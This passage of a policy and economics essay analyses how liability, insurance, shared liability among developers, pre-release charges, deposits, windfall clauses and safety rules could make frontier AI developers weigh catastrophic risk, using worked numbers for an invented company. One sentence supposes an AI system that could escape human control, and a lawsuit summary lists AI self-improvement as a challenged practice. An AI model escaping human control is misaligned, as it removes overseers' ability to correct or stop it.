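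In September 2026, the debate was about whether to reduce developers' liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). Later that month, he told CNBC that AI companies had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield", and he rejected the request, saying "We will not do that" (Pringle, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*, 2026).

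The evidence that developers asked for such immunity from lawsuits is weak. Pringle's article gives only Bessent's description of the request and quotes no company making it. The article reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the government to help make safety standards binding worldwide and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted governments to put guardrails around AI, but neither of these is a request for immunity.

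Bessent may have been thinking of a different exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that month on an attempt to exempt AI companies from some competition law. Such an exemption could let rivals legally agree to slow down, but it would not excuse them from paying people their models injure.

In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, which Weil quotes, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and this contributed to the harm. This is close to a negligence standard. Weil objects that the best known practices may not be good enough, and that liability after a catastrophe comes too late if nobody is left to sue. The letter does not show what Anthropic or other developers said privately in 2026.

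A real liability shield would make the externality worse. If damages made up half of the invented company's $500 billion loss and Congress removed them, its break-even probability would rise from 9.1% to 50/300, or 16.7%. Refusing the shield would prevent that increase but would not narrow the existing gap between the company and the world. Bessent also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", which overlooks the pressure from rivals.

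### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to try to prevent the harm instead of collecting money afterwards. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, they ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices.

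Descriptions differ on how much the order would stop. Swenson reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the groups, describes the target more narrowly as advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices that the complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on these claims and no defendant had filed a response.

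An injunction avoids the main weaknesses of damages. It doesn't depend on the company's assets, and it doesn't require an earlier accident to serve as a warning or survivors who can sue. An order that bound all five companies would also stop them from racing each other.

The groups still have to persuade a judge that the danger justifies such an order. Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's 25% estimate. That estimate covers all of AI, so it doesn't measure how much risk the next model adds.

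The groups may also have trouble showing they are entitled to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time countering the practice, which may help the groups.

A complete freeze would stop good releases as well as bad ones. The release in the invented example would be a good one if its risk were 3% instead of 6%, and the freeze would still stop it. The order would also bind only the five American defendants, so a Chinese developer could still release an equally dangerous model.

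## Insurance and shared liability

A court can't collect more than a company owns, but the law could require developers to buy insurance, or require their rivals to pay what a bankrupt developer can't. Either rule would leave more money for the victims of a disaster and give someone outside the company a financial reason to check its work before a release.

### How a premium changes a decision

An insurer turns a large, unlikely loss into a smaller, regular cost. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion, an insurer that covers the whole loss has to charge at least 1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year, plus expenses and profit.

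This premium can make a company more careful if the company couldn't have paid for the accident itself. Without insurance, a start-up worth $1 billion has an expected loss of only $10 million a year, so it won't spend $60 million a year on a precaution that removes the danger. If the law makes it buy full cover, and the insurer waives the $100 million annual premium for customers that take the precaution, the start-up saves $40 million a year by taking it. But it wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $100 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

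Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A company rich enough to pay the $10 billion would take the precaution if it had no insurance. If it is fully insured and the insurer can't tell whether it has taken the precaution, the company pays $100 million either way and has no reason to spend another $60 million on the precaution. Insurers try to prevent this by inspecting their customers, making them pay the first part of any loss, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's conditions.

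### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out a framework for predicting whether insurers will prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines a safety standard for AI agents with insurance, so his employer could profit from the policies he recommends. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he finished the research before he joined AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

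The first of the framework's two steps is to find out why companies would take too little care without insurance. For example, they might be unable to pay for the harm, they might expect a government rescue, or their managers might leave before a rare accident happens. The stronger these reasons are, the more an insurer could help. The second step is to judge whether insurers would make the effort, which depends on the customers, the type of risk, the type of insurer and how many insurers compete.

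Insurers have a mixed record at preventing harm. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends the institute as a model for AI, because insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong. Trout also cites a study in which drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. But another study he cites found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent wrongdoing.

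Trout thinks insurance for frontier AI has the most potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders. When a product injures its own customers, they stop buying it, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. He was surprised to conclude that bankruptcy is not the main problem. He doesn't expect Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He is more worried about the race for customers, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. He may be right about bankruptcy for a $20 billion accident, but it matters far more when the harm is $5 trillion.

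An accurate premium does not stop a race, as Trout recognises, because it leaves each developer with the same costs and benefits to weigh. An insurer might even accept a release that harms the world. At a 6% risk, it could sell the invented company $20 billion of cover for $1.2 billion plus a profit. The company would still expect to gain almost $16 billion, while the release would cost the world $65 billion on average.

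Trout therefore relies on the other things insurers can do, such as enforcing safety codes, paying for research and refusing to insure reckless companies. An insurer with several developers as customers doesn't mind which of them wins the race. No insurer could cover human extinction, but he expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would often make extinction less likely too.

He wants a narrow law that requires a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but doesn't apply to routine accidents. Ideally they would all use one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The law would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. A single insurer would keep the full benefit of its safety research and wouldn't have to cut prices to win customers. Because one claim could ruin it, it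 would also have to work out which developers are dangerous before an accident happened.

A single insurer would also have a lot of power over the industry. If developers owned it and nobody could release a frontier model without its approval, those developers could keep out new competitors by refusing to insure them or by charging them too much.

### How much insurers can pay

In the invented case, the developer can't pay for $4.5 trillion of the harm. Trout's practical limit of about $20 billion per company is less than 0.5% of that. All American property and casualty insurers combined hold only about $1.1 trillion in surplus, meaning money beyond what they expect to owe, and they also need it for hurricanes and fires.

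But insurance doesn't have to cover all the harm to give the company the right incentive. The table assumes that cover starts only after the company has lost its own $500 billion, and that the insurer knows the risk and charges exactly the expected cost.

| Cover beyond the company's assets | Premium at a 6% risk | Company's expected payoff at a 6% risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
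| None | 0 | +$17 billion | 9.1% |
| $20 billion | $1.2 billion | +$15.8 billion | 8.8% |
| $500 billion | $30 billion | −$13 billion | 4.76% |
| $4.5 trillion | $270 billion | −$253 billion | 1.0% |

With $500 billion of insurance cover, the highest risk the company would accept for a release would match the highest risk worth accepting for the world, because the company would pay for 20% of the losses and capture 20% of the gains. Full cover would make it too cautious, since it would pay for all the losses but still capture only 20% of the gains. The $20 billion of cover that insurers might realistically offer would barely change its decision.

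Investors could provide some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Existing catastrophe bonds, mostly for storms and earthquakes, total only about $60 billion. If all of that money moved to AI, it would cover a little over 1% of the $4.5 trillion.

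In 2026 many insurers were offering less cover for AI. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) reports that since January, standard wording from the data company Verisk has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. At least six large insurers had also filed their own exclusions. However, most insurers had not said whether they cover AI losses, according to a September study by the research organisation RAND, described in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026).

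A company with one of these silent policies may find out only in court whether it is covered. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, so a silent policy may well pay when a chatbot gives bad advice. Specialist insurers are also starting to cover such mistakes. Lloyd's of London, for example, has introduced a policy for losses from AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*).

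Existing insurance policies offer less protection against catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also cap the payout on each claim. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns insurers may lack the expertise to cover catastrophes.

### The nuclear precedent

American insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. They would not sell enough cover for a reactor accident, and electricity companies would not build reactors without it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. The system now has two layers of money and a cap:

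1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident does more harm than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the cost. They pay up to about $166 million for each reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year.
3. Once this money runs out, the industry owes the victims nothing more. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate them, but it has not committed itself to any amount.

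With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. A serious accident could cost much more. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion, excluding the clean-up.

The cap works as a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor, whereas the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The subsidy's value depends on how likely the worst accidents are, and there have been too few of them to tell.

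Copying the liability cap for AI could be worse than doing nothing. If the invented company's $500 billion loss consisted entirely of damages, and a law capped those damages at $16 billion, its break-even probability would rise from 9.1% to 76%.

The first two layers are better models. Private insurers inspect nuclear plants and charge safer ones less. The shared layer charges every reactor the same, but it reduces the need for a rescue. The government used to promise to cover operators itself, but Trout notes that it phased this out and made the industry carry more of the risk so that companies would not rely on taxpayers.

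*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on the nuclear system to propose three layers of coverage for AI: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the largest losses. Victims could then rely on government money that Price-Anderson does not guarantee. But unless developers paid for the federal layer according to their risk, taxpayers would bear the cost of the worst disasters and developers would have no more reason to prevent them.

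### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer goes bankrupt, the other frontier developers pay whatever damages it cannot. He modelled the plan on the state associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

Suppose there are five developers, each worth $500 billion. If one causes the $5 trillion catastrophe, it loses its $500 billion and the other four pay up to $2 trillion between them, for a total of $2.5 trillion, or half the harm. The real amount would be smaller, because much of a developer's market value would vanish in a catastrophe.

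The developer at fault still loses only its own $500 billion, so its break-even probability stays at 9.1%. Any effect the plan has comes from exposing the developer's rivals to losses from the release. At a 6% risk, each of the four rivals now has an expected loss of $30 billion from a model it didn't build, for a total of $120 billion. The developer expects to gain only $17 billion from the release, so all five companies would be better off if the rivals paid it $20 billion to wait. Coase described this kind of bargain, and here it would involve five companies instead of billions of people.

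They could also strike a cheaper bargain. The testing that would halve the risk costs $20 billion but is worth only $16.5 billion to the company, a shortfall of $3.5 billion. It would also reduce each rival's expected loss by $15 billion, so even a single rival would gain by contributing $4 billion to cover the shortfall.

Rivals would first have to know how dangerous the model was, and a developer has good reason not to show competitors a model it hasn't released. The companies could hire an independent inspector that keeps commercial secrets. Competition law might hinder safety agreements, so Friedman suggests writing an exemption into the statute.

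Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, revenue and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). These measure size better than safety. A developer that spent $20 billion on testing would still have the same computing power, so the formula would not lower its share. Friedman warns that rules based on a model's size may miss small but dangerous models, and his formula has the same weakness.

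Developers might take more risks if they knew others would pay. Friedman thinks the cleanest safeguard is to collect from rivals only after the developer at fault has run out of money. He also considers earlier help for a company whose collapse would do further damage, for instance because it was close to a breakthrough in safety. Earlier help could encourage risk-taking. If a catastrophe did $500 billion of harm and rivals paid everything above the first $100 billion, the developer's break-even probability of catastrophe would rise from 9.1% to 33%. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan, which would restore some of the developer's incentive to avoid risk.

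Shared liability could also make a race between developers worse. If a rival is certain to release, a company has more reason to release too when the rival's catastrophe would cost it everything, as in the earlier example of two models with the same flaw. Shared liability moves companies towards this situation because holding back no longer protects their assets. Unless developers can stop or improve each other's releases, shared liability gives them less reason to be careful with their own.

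Rivals that shared a developer's liability would want it to be careful, but after an accident they would want a court to find that it was not responsible, since they would otherwise have to pay. The engineers best able to explain what went wrong would mostly work for companies that could go bankrupt if the court found the developer responsible.

### A mutual insurer for developers

In a September 2026 Lawfare article, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have experts from member companies review incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, and Trout works there. The company has raised $40 million (Neely, *AIUC $40m*, 2026). Their experience of insuring AI is useful, but they also have a financial interest in the idea.

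They argue that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in settlements written by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong. In another article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

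A mutual would have permanent staff to carry out the inspections that Friedman leaves rivals to organise, and it would collect money before a disaster. But if five developers each paid in $2 billion a year, the fund would hold only $100 billion after ten years without claims, ignoring interest. That is 2% of the harm in the invented case, whereas Friedman's plan could in theory cover half.

The two ideas could be combined. Friedman expects that developers who had to pay for each other's disasters might set up a mutual to protect themselves, as many large American law firms have done. Its members could lose far more than the fund, which would give them a stronger reason to enforce its rules. But they would still be protecting their own money, so they might approve a release that benefited the five companies and harmed everyone else.

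After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The industry's mutual insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums. The arrangement shows that companies can accept close inspection by their peers when one accident could hurt them all. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they lost few customers by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how to build a better model.

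### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking, is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) use it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* to argue against relying on insurers for AI safety. According to Trout, they found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information, which reduced companies' liability but made harm more likely.

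An earlier study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, based on more than 60 interviews, explains how this happens. After a hack, the company's insurer often sends it to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators so that their findings stay confidential. To keep those findings out of court, the lawyer may tell the investigators not to recommend improvements and may share the results with only a few of the company's staff. This helps protect the company in lawsuits but makes another hack more likely.

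Trout accepts that this is the worst way for insurance to fail. His main answer is strict liability, which reduces what a company gains by hiding its carelessness and so makes preventing accidents a better way to save money. He also expects more from an insurer with a few large customers than from one with thousands of small ones, because it can study each customer closely.

Strict liability would remove only some of the reasons for secrecy. A developer could still avoid paying damages by hiding evidence that its model caused an accident. If courts also awarded punitive damages based on the risk the developer could have foreseen, keeping records of internal warnings could increase the amount it owed.

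It would also be hard to tell whether an AI insurer was reducing the risk of catastrophe. Cyber insurers can learn from thousands of claims, but an insurer of AI catastrophes might go decades without a claim. If it cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 82% to 90%, so a careless insurer would probably have the same clean record as a good one. Smaller incidents would give better evidence if developers reported them honestly.

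## Taxes, deposits and profit-sharing

No court could collect $4.5 trillion from a company worth $500 billion after a catastrophe. But a government could charge the company before the release for the expected harm to other people, which is $270 billion if the chance of a $4.5 trillion catastrophe is 6%. The charge works even if neither the company nor the courts would survive the disaster.

### Calculating the charge

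A charge of $270 billion would be too high, because other people can also expect to benefit from the release. The right charge is the difference between the two:

charge = p × (H − A) − (1 − p) × (Gw − Gf)

In the invented case, the expected benefit to others is $188 billion, so the charge is $270 billion − $188 billion = $82 billion. This lowers the company's expected payoff from $17 billion to −$65 billion, which equals the release's expected value to the world, so the company holds the model back.

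| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Expected benefit to others | Charge | Company's payoff before the charge | Company's payoff after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $135 billion | $194 billion | −$59 billion (a subsidy) | +$33.5 billion | +$92.5 billion |
| 4% | $180 billion | $192 billion | −$12 billion (a subsidy) | +$28 billion | +$40 billion |
| 6% | $270 billion | $188 billion | $82 billion | +$17 billion | −$65 billion |

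At 4%, if a government charged the company for the whole $180 billion of expected harm and ignored the benefit, the company's $28 billion payoff would become a $152 billion loss. The charge would block a release worth $40 billion to the world.

The government can get the decision right without the exact figure. At a 6% risk, any charge above $17 billion stops the release. A flat fee of $23.8 billion, the company's expected payoff at the world's break-even probability of 4.76%, would work at every level of risk. The company would pay it and release the model only if it estimated the risk to be below that probability, so the government wouldn't have to estimate p.

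But a flat fee gives the company no extra reason to make the model safer. Under the formula, the company's charge falls by $47 billion for each percentage point of risk it removes. Suppose again that $20 billion of testing would lower the risk from 6% to 3%. With the formula, the company would test and release the model, and expect to gain $72.5 billion. With the flat fee, it would expect to lose $10.3 billion by doing the same, so it would wait, even though the release would be good for the world.

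### How this differs from a pollution tax

A textbook pollution tax applies to each extra unit of pollution, regardless of what customers gain from the product. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and each unit causes $20 of smoke damage. In a competitive market, a $20 tax raises the price from $100 to $120. Customers who value the product at less than $120 stop buying it, and each of them was gaining less than $20 from the purchase. The government doesn't need to know what the product is worth to anyone, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy at the higher price.

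In this analysis, a release either happens or doesn't, so a tax that stops it denies the model even to customers who value it far above its price. The government therefore has to estimate the total benefit to others and subtract it when setting the tax.

Some harms from AI grow with use, as scams probably do, and a tax on each use could reduce them. Such a tax would do little to prevent a catastrophe that a single terrorist could cause by using a model once.

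### When the catastrophe is extinction

If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and that loss is valued at $8 quadrillion, the expected harm is $800 billion. Subtracting the $200 billion benefit to others leaves a charge of $600 billion. The company is worth less than that, so the charge effectively bans the release. A ban is the right result because the release would cost the world about $550 billion on average.

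At a risk of 1 in 100,000, however, the expected harm is only $80 billion, and the formula gives a subsidy of $120 billion. Nobody can reliably tell these two risks apart before a release, so the government would be guessing when it chose between a ban and a large subsidy.

### What a government could tax

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to spread its costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight. They compare possible taxes without recommending one. They argue that a tax must be based on something the government can verify from records, such as electricity use, purchases of computing power or profits.

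Catastrophic risk fails this test. Faivre and Cen call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". A government could instead tax models by size, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies would restructure to stay just below any threshold. The government could also give tax relief to models that do well on safety tests, though a company might learn to pass the tests without making its models much safer.

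One proposal for addressing the dangers of large models is to tax excess or windfall profits, meaning profits above some ordinary level. This tax would fall on the companies that gain most from these models, but it would treat careful and careless developers alike.

A windfall tax could still improve the decision to release. If it took half of the invented company's $50 billion gain and left its possible loss at $500 billion, the company's break-even probability would fall from 9.1% to 4.76% (25/525). This would match the world's break-even probability, because the company would then receive 10% of the gains and bear 10% of the losses. But a tax on all profits would also reduce what the company has to lose, because most of its value comes from future profits. If the tax halved both the gain and the loss, the break-even probability would stay at 9.1%.

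Paying for oversight may be the strongest of the three reasons to tax catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen report that Congress allotted up to $10 million for 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Tax revenue could pay for tests that are worth far more to the public than to the developer, like the perfect safety test in the invented case. Tobacco offers a precedent, since fees from manufacturers help fund their regulator. Tax bills can also pass the US Senate with a simple majority, which many other AI laws could not.

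### When developers and regulators disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers developers who are more optimistic than the regulator, when the regulator can't tell how optimistic each developer is.

A tax equal to the harm actually done would work if everyone agreed about the risk and developers could pay in full. But a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay too little. If the regulator puts the chance of $10 billion in harm at 5%, the expected tax is $500 million, but a developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $100 million.

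Charging in advance solves part of this problem, because the regulator can use its own estimate of the harm to others. But the developer is still optimistic about its own losses. If the regulator puts the invented company's risk at 5%, the release is worth −$12.5 billion to the world and the formula gives a charge of $35 billion. A company that agrees with the regulator expects to gain $22.5 billion before the charge, so it waits, but one that puts the risk at 1% expects to gain $44.5 billion, so it pays the charge and releases the model.

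The charge would have to be $57 billion to bring the optimistic company's payoff down to −$12.5 billion. The company could save $22 billion by pretending to be as worried as the regulator, so the regulator can't find the right charge by asking the company how worried it is.

In the model, the best tax on a full release is either zero or all of the developer's revenue, which amounts to approving the release or banning it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a process with two stages:

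1. The regulator allows a low-risk model to go on sale at once. For a riskier one, it requires a test with a limited number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

Optimistic developers want to test on more people than the regulator wants them to, so they all test on the maximum number allowed. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what they believe.

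A larger test is more likely to reveal the danger, but each extra user helps less than the last:

chance of learning the risk = (number of test users / number needed for certainty)^α

Suppose α is 0.5 and a test on a million users is certain to work. A test on 10,000 users then has a 10% chance of working, and a test on 250,000 has a 50% chance. If the information is worth $1 billion and each test user adds $1,000 of expected harm beyond the benefit of use, the best test size is 250,000 users. A developer that values the information equally but counts only $625 of harm per user would choose 640,000.

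The paper cites Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a limited release meant to reveal risks. But in the paper's model, harm grows with the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws the product. A small test offers much less protection if one user could build a weapon or the system could escape human control. When a release can't be undone, the recommended policy is simply to allow or forbid it.

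The paper also judges every outcome by the regulator's estimates and assumes that developers are never more worried than the regulator. Its case against taxes is convincing when the regulator is better informed. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy would block useful models.

### Money posted before release

In the race to AGI that Tan describes, a possible catastrophe doesn't deter either player, because both would suffer it whoever released first. He proposes a loss that only the leader would face. Before releasing AGI, the leader would post a deposit, K, and get it back if the release proved safe. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs become:

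leader = π × V − (1 − π) × (D + K) − I

follower = −(1 − π) × D

When the two are equal, D cancels as before but K does not, and the threshold for pre-emptive release is:

V = (I + (1 − π) × K) / π

With the same illustrative values as before (a 90% chance that AGI is safe, a loss of 1,000 to each player and a release cost of 10), the deposit has these effects:

| Deposit | Pre-emptive release above | What this threshold matches |
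|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | Tan's original race |
| 1,000 (equal to D) | 122 | A player with no rival |
| 2,000 (twice D) | 233 | A planner who counts both players' losses |

Tan concludes that closing the suicide region requires a deposit of twice D. But by his own thresholds, the region lies between 11 and 122, so a deposit equal to D is enough. Doubling the deposit also makes the players wait as long as the planner would.

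The formula also doesn't match the rule he describes. It multiplies the deposit by 1 − π, as if the leader lost the money only in a catastrophe. In the text, the leader loses it for releasing AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, the leader would lose the whole deposit after any uncertified release, so the threshold would be (I + K) / π. A deposit of 100 would raise the threshold to 122 and a deposit of 200 would raise it to 233, so the deposits could be a tenth as large and have the same effect.

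This difference matters even more for a company with limited liability. Suppose the invented company deposits $20 billion of its own cash and loses it only in a catastrophe. The deposit doesn't change its expected payoff, because it would lose all its assets in a catastrophe anyway. If it instead loses the deposit for any uncertified release, its gain without a catastrophe falls from $50 billion to $30 billion. At a 6% risk, its expected payoff is then 0.94 × $30 billion − $30 billion, or −$1.8 billion, so it won't release the model without a certificate. Anthropic, which held more than $110 billion in cash in mid-2026, could afford such a deposit.

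Once the company has a certificate, it gets the deposit back and its calculation is the same as before. The arrangement therefore works only if the certifier refuses to certify models that are too dangerous for the world, even if they would be profitable for the company.

Deposits and bonds are common in other industries. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) lists performance bonds, through which insurers or specialised guarantors guarantee building contractors' work, and escrow accounts, in which online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment. It proposes similar protection for people who hire AI agents, with the fee held until the work passes an evaluation. A bank could easily hold a developer's deposit in the same way. The certifier would have a harder job, because it is much more difficult to check that a frontier model is safe than that a parcel has arrived.

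### Sharing the winner's prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a share, S, of the prize, which makes coming second less frightening. To find the share that makes the players wait as long as the planner would, he sets the pre-emptive threshold equal to the planner's:

I / ((1 − 2S) × π) = (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

Cancelling π and solving for S gives:

S = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

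With the illustrative values, this is 100/210, or 47.6%. If D is only 100, the share is 33.3%, and it approaches one half as D grows. An even split is simpler and nearly as accurate. Neither player would then gain by coming first, so each would release only when it expected a profit. With half the prize, each expects a profit when V exceeds 244, which is close to the planner's threshold of 233.

Sharing would also end the prisoner's dilemma between the two invented companies, because each would do better by waiting whatever its rival did. If one releases alone, it gains $50 billion and the other loses $20 billion. Suppose they agree to split the net gain of $30 billion equally. At a 6% risk, a company that releases alone then expects 0.94 × $15 billion − $30 billion = −$15.9 billion, compared with zero if both wait. If its rival releases, it expects −$15.9 billion by waiting and −$20.6 billion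 by releasing too.

However, the agreement could make the companies too cautious. They would release only at a risk below 15/515, or 2.9%, because they would still ignore what customers gain. Competition authorities would also have good reason to object, since companies that share profits have little incentive to compete on price.

### Windfall clauses

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the original version, developers promise to give a large part of any enormous future profits to good causes, not to their rivals. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, safety work slows a developer down, so the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

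chance of avoiding disaster = lead / enmity

Enmity measures how much a developer minds losing the race, from 0 if a rival's victory is as good as its own to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25%. The clause replaces enmity with a smaller number:

new enmity = enmity × (1 − share pledged) / (1 − share pledged × d)

Here d measures how little the developer values the donations. It is 0 if the developer values them as much as keeping the money and 1 if it doesn't value them at all. If developers pledge 80% of the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.19, which is smaller than the lead, so the leader can choose complete safety. On a scale where winning safely without a clause is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84 and the loser's from 0.05 to 0.68.

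If d is 1, the new enmity equals the old one and the clause does not improve safety. A developer that cared only about its own money would take as much risk as before. Tan's version would still influence that developer because the money goes to the other player. The original clause is therefore best suited to developers that already care about the public good but fear losing to a rival.

Bova and colleagues find that developers would benefit from signing the clause in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is very dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no developer gives up money alone. In their model, developers rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

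Profit-sharing works only if the winner pays. Courts could enforce a profit-sharing clause between ordinary companies, but Bova and colleagues note O'Keefe's concern that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. No court could force payment between the United States and China even today.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list escrow among their more speculative ways for the United States to reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI. A neutral country could hold the money, so the loser wouldn't have to trust the winner to pay. But Patell and Guest warn that if AI brings enormous growth, sums that look large today may later seem trivial. A country might then give up its deposit without much regret. A share of the prize would grow with the prize, but the winner would control that share.

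## Safety rules and limits on the pace of development

A government can also ban a dangerous release instead of charging the developer for it. A ban can stop a company that couldn't pay an $82 billion charge or $5 trillion in damages, but someone has to decide which releases to ban.

### Rules before harm or lawsuits after it

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between safety rules and liability depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

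Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which is a reason to favour liability. Suppose a company's engineers know that a $10 million fix would remove more risk than a $1 billion testing programme. A company that expects to pay for accidents will choose the fix, but a regulator that doesn't know about the fix will require the tests. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and writing more detailed rules as regulators learn. But they also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so regulators would have to closely monitor how companies apply the principles.

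Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to use liability for small accidents and safety rules for large ones. The hypothetical company could pay in full for any accident costing up to $500 billion, but it could cover only a tenth of the damage from the $5 trillion catastrophe.

Safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits when a company might escape liability for the harm it causes. Victims may not be able to prove which model helped a criminal, or the harm may appear years later. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident and victims would win only half the time, the company expects to pay $50 million instead of $100 million, so it won't spend $60 million on a precaution that would prevent the accident.

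Liability costs less to run than safety rules, because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows this for negligence. Suppose a government inspects 100 releases at $20 million each, which costs $2 billion in total. If one of them causes an accident, a court has to investigate only that one, and can afford to do so in more detail. This advantage matters little for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and $20 million is only 0.03% of the $65 billion that the invented release costs the world on average.

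Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. By his criteria, courts can deal with a chatbot that gives bad advice about refunds, but preventing catastrophes requires rules. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and some companies can't pay damages or won't be sued. Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as also wanting regulation "in addition to" existing product liability rules, "not either alone".

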